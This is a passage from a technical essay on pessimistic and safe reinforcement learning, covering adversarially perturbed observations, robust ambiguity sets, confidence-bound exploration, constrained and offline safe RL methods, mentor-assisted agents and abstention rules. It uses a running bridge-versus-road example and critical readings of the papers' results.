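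Their main concern is temporally coupled attacks, in which each false reading has to stay fairly close to the previous one, so the error can build up gradually. The critic uses the worst permitted shift at every step and doesn't model this link between readings. This still covers coupled attacks that stay within the same limit. A separate part of the method limits how strongly successive rewards are correlated and how suddenly their distribution can change, which should make the rewards harder for an attacker to learn to predict.

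Xu and colleagues tested TCRL with a simulated ball and a simulated car. Each had to circle a hazard in one task and move fast between two boundaries in another. The most informative comparison is with an agent trained against a max-cost attacker, which picks false readings that raise the expected cost but doesn't link them over time. The table gives the average safety cost of both agents under each kind of attack.

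| Task | TCRL, coupled attack | Max-cost-trained agent, coupled attack | TCRL, max-cost attack | Max-cost-trained agent, max-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 3.84 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 8.58 |
| Ball, run | 1.56 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 4.58 |
| Car, circle | 2.38 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.74 |
| Car, run | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Each agent did best against the attack it was designed for. TCRL's advantage under the coupled attack is large for the ball but small for the car. The abstract's claim that TCRL cuts the cost by up to 190.77 times comes from the car's run task, where an agent trained on random noise had a cost of 34.52. On that task, TCRL only halved the cost compared with the agent in the table, and the difference is smaller than the reported spread of either figure.

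Removing the worst-case critic raised the cost under the coupled attack in all four tasks, for example from 1.56 to 27.60 in the ball's run task. Removing the restrictions on rewards lowered the reward in every task but also reduced the cost to zero in two of them. The critic therefore seems to provide most of the safety.

The coupled attacker was probably not the worst possible one. It was meant to lower the agent's reward and raise its cost, with less weight on the cost. But TCRL earned more reward under this attack than with no attack in all four tasks, for example 900 instead of 760 in the car's run task, while its cost rose by only 0.18. Leaving the readings unchanged would have served the attacker's objective better. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to TCRL's defensive training. Whatever the reason, low costs against this attacker don't rule out greater harm from a stronger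 one.

False readings can also mean that no single fixed policy is best from every starting state, so a pessimistic agent's estimates may never settle. Under some assumptions about the rewards and transitions, *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) still gives a limit on how far such an agent can fall short of the best result possible without attacks.

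### Does the answer just reflect the designer's choice?

A critic could object that the designer has decided the result in advance by choosing the upper limit. At the river, a limit of 0.03 leads to the bridge and a limit of 0.05 leads to the road, and the theory doesn't determine which limit is right.

Decker and Sester's experiments show how much the choice can matter. In one, the agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads, then either bets a dollar on whether the next throw will have more heads or fewer, or declines to bet. If the number stays the same, it loses the bet. They trained one agent on fair coins only, another on two possible chances of heads, 0.5 and 0.6, and a third with a wide Wasserstein set around the fair coins. The table shows each agent's profit in dollars over 100,000 simulated rounds.

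| True chance of heads | Fair coins only | 0.5 or 0.6 | Wide set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −521 | −4,283 | 16,771 |
| 0.4 | 23,175 | 15,161 | 13,415 |
| 0.5 | 35,244 | 30,484 | 9,925 |
| 0.6 | 23,227 | 29,857 | 13,366 |
| 0.7 | −1,387 | 13,212 | 17,345 |

The first two agents behave differently only after a throw with six heads. With fair coins, the next throw has a 62% chance of fewer heads, so the first agent bets on that. If each coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, that chance is only 37%, so the second agent doesn't bet. Not betting helps if the coins favour heads, but if they favour tails, the second agent misses good bets and earns less than the agent with no robustness. The agent with the wide set never loses money in this range, but with fair coins it earns less than a third as much as the first agent.

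They found a similar pattern when agents predicted whether Alphabet's share price would rise or fall each day. The robust agent used a list of four models, one based on all the training data and the others on volatile, falling and rising periods. It avoided losses in both test periods, but its average score in the second was the lowest of the seven strategies they compared.

One reply is that an agent without an ambiguity set also relies on an assumption, that its single model is exactly right. The agent trained on fair coins lost money when the chance of heads was 0.3 or 0.7. And the designer's assumption doesn't have to be perfect. Klima and colleagues trained Q(κ) with η = 0.1, then varied the true probability of an attack from 0.025 to 0.2. Q(κ) still beat the other standard methods in the puddle grid at every probability they tested.

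Data can replace some of the designer's judgement. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), for example, the agent plans for the worst of the models that make up, say, 95% of its belief, and this set can shrink as it learns. Morimoto and Atkeson used a cautious, robust controller to collect the data safely. It kept the robot upright long enough to learn the effects of the strong friction. When they redesigned the controller with the improved model, its control cost fell from 17.1 to 11.3.

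None of these replies helps with a danger that the designer has left out. If the bridge always holds in every model in the set, its worst average is 1 and the agent keeps crossing. Heger's agent would at least change its route after the first collapse.

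## How should an agent treat actions it has hardly tried?

Before that first collapse, though, Heger's agent isn't cautious about the bridge at all. Q̂-learning is pessimistic only about outcomes the agent has already experienced. Its low starting values make it optimistic about everything else, and after ten clean crossings the bridge's entry is still only 1. Researchers usually call the rule pessimistic, and Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, call its pessimism extreme. They cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that this pessimism did more harm than good.

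Ten clean crossings are weak evidence that the bridge is safe, because a bridge that collapsed on a quarter of all crossings would still have about a 6% chance of surviving ten. A more careful agent could calculate the highest plausible collapse rate. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean crossings is (1 − p)ⁿ. The agent can set this chance to 0.05 and solve for p to get the 95% upper confidence bound, then put that bound into the formula for the bridge's average cost, 1 + 99p.

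| Clean crossings | Heger's entry | Upper bound on the collapse rate | Upper bound on the average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 25.9% | 26.6 |
| 50 | 1 | 5.8% | 6.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.0% | 3.9 |

An agent that compared the last column with the road's cost of 5 would need 73 clean crossings before it preferred the bridge. About one agent in 20 would make 299 clean crossings in a row and end up with a bound that is too low, slightly below the true average of 1.99.

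An agent that judges an action by an upper bound on its average cost becomes less cautious as it tries the action more often, because the bound only accounts for uncertainty about the average. After 1,000 crossings with ten collapses, the upper bound is about 2.7, so the agent takes the bridge, although Heger's agent would have stopped using it after the first collapse.

The calculation also assumes that the agent knows how much a collapse would cost. If the cost could be 1,000 instead of 100, the bound after 100 clean crossings would be 30.5 instead of 3.9. Clean crossings don't show how high the cost could be, so the designer has to supply an upper limit.

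A more serious problem is that an agent that acts on the bound never makes the 73 crossings. It starts with an estimate of 100 for the bridge, so it takes the road and learns nothing about the bridge. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes an extreme case called the Heaven or Hell problem. One of two untried actions brings an unlimited gain and the other an unlimited loss, and the agent can only guess which is which. To explore safely, an agent needs outside help, such as a policy it already knows to be safe, a reason to think that similar actions have similar results, or someone to ask.

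### Paying for trials out of the safety budget

In DOPE+, the method Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) present in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, the agent maximises reward over episodes of H steps and must keep the expected cost of every episode within a budget. It starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below that budget, and the difference leaves room to try other actions.

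Suppose the bridge is quicker than the road. The road is the baseline, with a cost of 5, and the agent's budget is 6. An agent that has never tried the bridge must allow for a cost of 100. It can still take the bridge on a randomly chosen 1 in 95 trips, which keeps its expected cost to at most 6. After ten clean crossings, the bound on the bridge's cost falls to 26.6, and the agent can take it on 4.6% of trips. After 58 clean crossings, the bound is below 6 and the agent can cross every time. With a budget of 5, it could never try the bridge.

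DOPE+ works with padded costs. For each state, action and step of the episode, the agent uses:

average observed cost + R + U, where R = √( log(HSAK/δ) / N )

N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of episodes, and δ sets the acceptable chance of error. The margin R halves each time N quadruples. The logarithm makes R large enough to cover the errors in all the estimates at once throughout learning, whereas the 95% bound in the table is valid only for a single check. U covers errors in the estimated transition probabilities, which matter because an action with a low cost may lead somewhere dangerous.

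These general-purpose margins are much wider than the exact ones. At the river there is no next state, so only R matters. With K = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, R is 41 after 100 crossings and 4.1 after 10,000.

At first, even the baseline's cost appears to exceed the budget once the agent has added the margins. The agent therefore follows the baseline for an initial period. Halving the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget makes this period four times as long. After that, the agent chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose cost, including the margins, fits the budget. To keep the margins from discouraging exploration, Yu and colleagues also add a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions, and the bonus is larger when the gap is small.

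They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 14δ, no episode's policy has an expected cost above the budget. The total reward lost while learning grows roughly as √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. "No violation" refers to the expected cost, so the agent that tries the bridge once in 95 trips keeps to its budget even if the bridge collapses on the first try.

In a test with three states, 30-step episodes and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ never exceeded the budget and lost less reward than DOPE, the method it improves on. But the agent can't have used the margins exactly as printed. Even for an action it took in every episode, U would exceed 100,000 per step, though a step can cost at most 1. With margins that wide, the agent would never leave its baseline. The theorem shows how the margins need to shrink as data accumulate, but a designer who wants the agent to learn in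 a reasonable time has to use smaller ones, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Falling back on a safe policy

A robot that moves through continuous space rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so it can't rely on visit counts. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses a learned model instead. In its method, SOOPER, several neural networks predict what will happen next. As in ORAC, disagreement between the networks is a sign of uncertainty, and the agent adds a penalty to the predicted cost of each step in proportion to that uncertainty. The agent also has a safe but mediocre policy, learned in a simulator or from old recordings.

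Before taking an action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to the padded cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the safe policy's action. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 4, and there is no discounting. It can take an action with a padded cost of 5 but not one with 7.

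The agent does its riskier practice inside the learned model, where a crash harms nothing. Each simulated run ends as soon as the safe policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. So the agent learns to look for routes that bring more reward without triggering the takeover. It also gets a bonus for going where the networks' predictions differ. Data from those places reduce the padding, so the agent can use actions it previously had to reject.

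Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the average loss of reward shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe in every model the agent considers possible, that the system changes smoothly, within known limits, and that random disturbances have the same distribution everywhere.

A collapsing bridge doesn't fit these assumptions, because the collapse is a rare jump in only one place. Smoothness also lets the agent learn about actions it hasn't tried. Driving around a bend at 10 metres per second gives it some evidence about doing so at 11, but trips by road give it no such evidence about the bridge. If the padded cost of the bridge starts at 100 and the budget is 6, the agent takes the road every time under SOOPER's rule.

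In five simulated tasks, the agent began with a policy from a simulator whose physics differed from the task's. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five and did at least as well as any other method that stayed within it. The researchers then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 control decisions a second. Over five repeats, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of the starting policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

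This is good evidence that the method works on a fast physical system, at least when a trustworthy policy is available and people can reset the car between attempts. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work. They also leave open how to limit the probability of reaching particular dangerous states, which matters more than expected cost when even one accident is unacceptable.

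### Learning from a fixed record

An agent can avoid exploration entirely by learning offline, from a fixed record of what people or other machines have done. It then does no damage while learning, but it can't test its estimates. *PEBL* (Smit, Ponnambalam and colleagues, 2021) explains that ordinary methods overrate actions that the record hardly covers. Suppose the record contains 1,000 trips by road and none by bridge, and a network happens to output a cost of 2 for the bridge. The agent prefers the bridge, and the same output lowers its estimates for every earlier state that leads to the river. With many untried actions, the agent will tend to pick the one whose cost it has underestimated most.

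One remedy is to penalise differences between networks' estimates, as SOOPER does. If four networks estimate the bridge's cost at 1, 3, 5 and 7, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. An agent that adds the two gets 6.2 and takes the road. This works only if the estimates differ where data are missing, so Smit and colleagues build a different random component into each network. A second remedy is to keep the agent close to the behaviour in the record, but this also limits how much it can improve on that behaviour.

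Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, adapted an offline method for an agent that is still exploring. The original method, conservative Q-learning, makes an agent underestimate the rewards of unfamiliar actions. They reversed the sign, so that a critic overestimates the probability of failure. While the critic fits its usual one-step estimates, training also pushes its predictions up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions in the record. In a table that fits the data exactly, the result is:

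Q(s, a) = average one-step estimate + α · ( π(a | s) / D(a | s) − 1 )

Here π is how often the policy takes action a in state s, D is how often that action was taken in that state in the record, and α sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the bridge accounts for 10% of the recorded choices and the policy now takes it half the time. With α = 0.05, the bridge's estimated failure probability rises by 0.2, from 0.01 to 0.21, and the road's falls by 0.02.

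But the increase depends on proportions, not the amount of data. The bridge gets the same 0.2 increase whether the record contains ten trips or 100,000, and the increase disappears once the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the record. Smit and colleagues similarly say that conservative Q-learning uses the concentration of data as a proxy for information.

The agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if the predicted failure probability is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted probability. The threshold becomes stricter when recent failures have been frequent. In five simulated robot tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer failures than with earlier safe exploration methods. They acknowledge that an agent that learns purely by exploring cannot avoid failure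 entirely, because it needs examples of failure to learn what failure is.

They also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update, but it can be too loose to use. One of its terms is divided by (1 − γ)², so with γ = 0.99 and the term's other two quantities at a modest 0.01, the term is 14. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is then uninformative unless the critic overestimates failure by enough to cancel this term.

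Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, apply the same kind of pessimism to fully offline learning. Their method, FASP, first gives every recorded action a danger score, the highest discounted cost in the steps that followed it. This is a reachability value estimated from recordings. A generative model then invents further combinations of state and action. A classifier picks out the unsafe ones, and the method treats a combination as unfamiliar if the generative model reconstructs it badly. The cost critic learns by solving:

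minimise the average of (Q(s, a) − one-step estimate)²

subject to: the average of Q over unsafe and unfamiliar combinations is at least ε

A second critic learns to predict low reward for the same combinations. (The printed training formula for that critic would raise the reward instead, apparently because of a sign error.) The condition on cost applies to an average, so one unfamiliar action can have an estimated cost of 0 if another has 2ε. The condition also can't help with a bridge that the generative model never generates.

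FASP stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks it was tested on from DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline learning. The scores are scaled so that a reward of 1 is about the best in the data and a cost below 1 is within the limit. FASP had an average reward of 0.72 and an average cost of 0.08. Two other methods had slightly higher average rewards, 0.74 and 0.76, but their average costs were 1.11 and 8.35.

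FISOR, which also uses reachability, is closer to FASP on safety. Its average reward was 0.48 and its average cost 0.25, but nearly all of that cost came from one of the nine tasks. Its cost was 0.00 in seven of the other eight, while FASP's was 0.00 in four of the nine. FASP's main advantage over FISOR is that it earned more reward, which it did in all nine tasks.

Tao and colleagues also varied the danger score above which an action counts as unsafe. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning and makes the agent more cautious. Each cell shows the reward, then the cost.

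| Danger threshold | Car, circle | Point robot, goal | Ant, velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

At the lowest threshold, the ant is perfectly safe but earns no reward. The best threshold also differs between tasks. At 0.75, the car stays within its limit and earns almost full reward, but the other two robots exceed their limits. Tao and colleagues could learn this by running each agent in a simulator. A designer with only the record would have to choose the threshold without that check.

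### Asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent takes a set of models that together make up a chosen share of its belief and plans for the worst one. It can also ask a mentor, such as a human, to act in its place.

Suppose the agent gives 90% of its belief to a model in which the bridge collapses on 1% of crossings and 10% to one in which it collapses on 20%. To cover 95% of its belief, it has to consider both models, so the bridge's worst average cost is 20.8 and the agent takes the road. If the mentor then crosses four times without a collapse, the first model's share rises above 95%. The agent drops the second model and puts the bridge's average cost at 1.99. An agent that had to cover 99.9% of its belief would need to see 23 crossings without a collapse before dropping the second model.

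Pessimism discourages the agent from exploring, so it leaves exploration to a mentor and decides at random when to ask. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own pessimistic forecast by more than a random amount, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before. The designer doesn't have to specify the event, as long as it belongs to a broad class chosen in advance. For example, if the bridge has never collapsed, any first collapse will probably happen while the mentor is in control.

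This guarantee is stronger than a limit on average cost because it covers failures nobody has thought of. But it applies to useful novelties as well as harmful ones, and it doesn't protect against the mentor's mistakes. It also requires the true world to be among the models the agent considers. The calculation is intractable for a rich enough set of models, so a practical agent could only approximate the ideal that the result describes.

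### Leaving unfamiliar cases alone

A mentor may not be available, so Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can only act or abstain. In each round, it sees a situation described by n numbers. Abstaining always earns 0. Acting means following an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and the average reward for acting can't change by more than L per unit of distance between situations. This limit on the rate of change replaces the earlier calculation's limit on the size of the loss.

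They first prove that an agent needs some caution, because one that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that caution isn't always enough. Suppose there are T rounds and every situation is at distance T from the familiar one. A single action could lose roughly L × T, but never acting could give up a gain of 1 in every round, and no agent can be sure of avoiding both.

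Their rule is to abstain whenever the distance exceeds log T. Within that distance, the agent divides the space into small boxes and acts in each box until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. So in familiar situations it is as optimistic about untried actions as Heger's agent. This optimism is acceptable because the distance limits the damage. With a million rounds and L = 1, the agent acts only up to a distance of about 14, where a single mistake loses at most about 14 on average.

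Liaw and Plaut prove that, for any fixed distribution of situations, the average loss per round shrinks to zero, but it can do so very slowly. Until T reaches about 24 million, the guarantee is no better than never acting, even when one number describes each situation and none of them is far away. This figure ignores constant factors and assumes that L and the noise term add up to 1. The guarantee gets much worse when each situation takes more numbers to describe. The agent must also know L, the amount of noise and T in advance, and the rule can fail if safety ends abruptly, as on a bridge that holds ten tonnes and breaks under eleven.

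The distance at which the agent is willing to act grows with T, since a longer run gives it more time to make up for a loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that this means no error in their model is irreparable in all circumstances, because the agent can make up for any loss if T is large enough. They suggest that future work could model permanent losses as states the agent can never escape.
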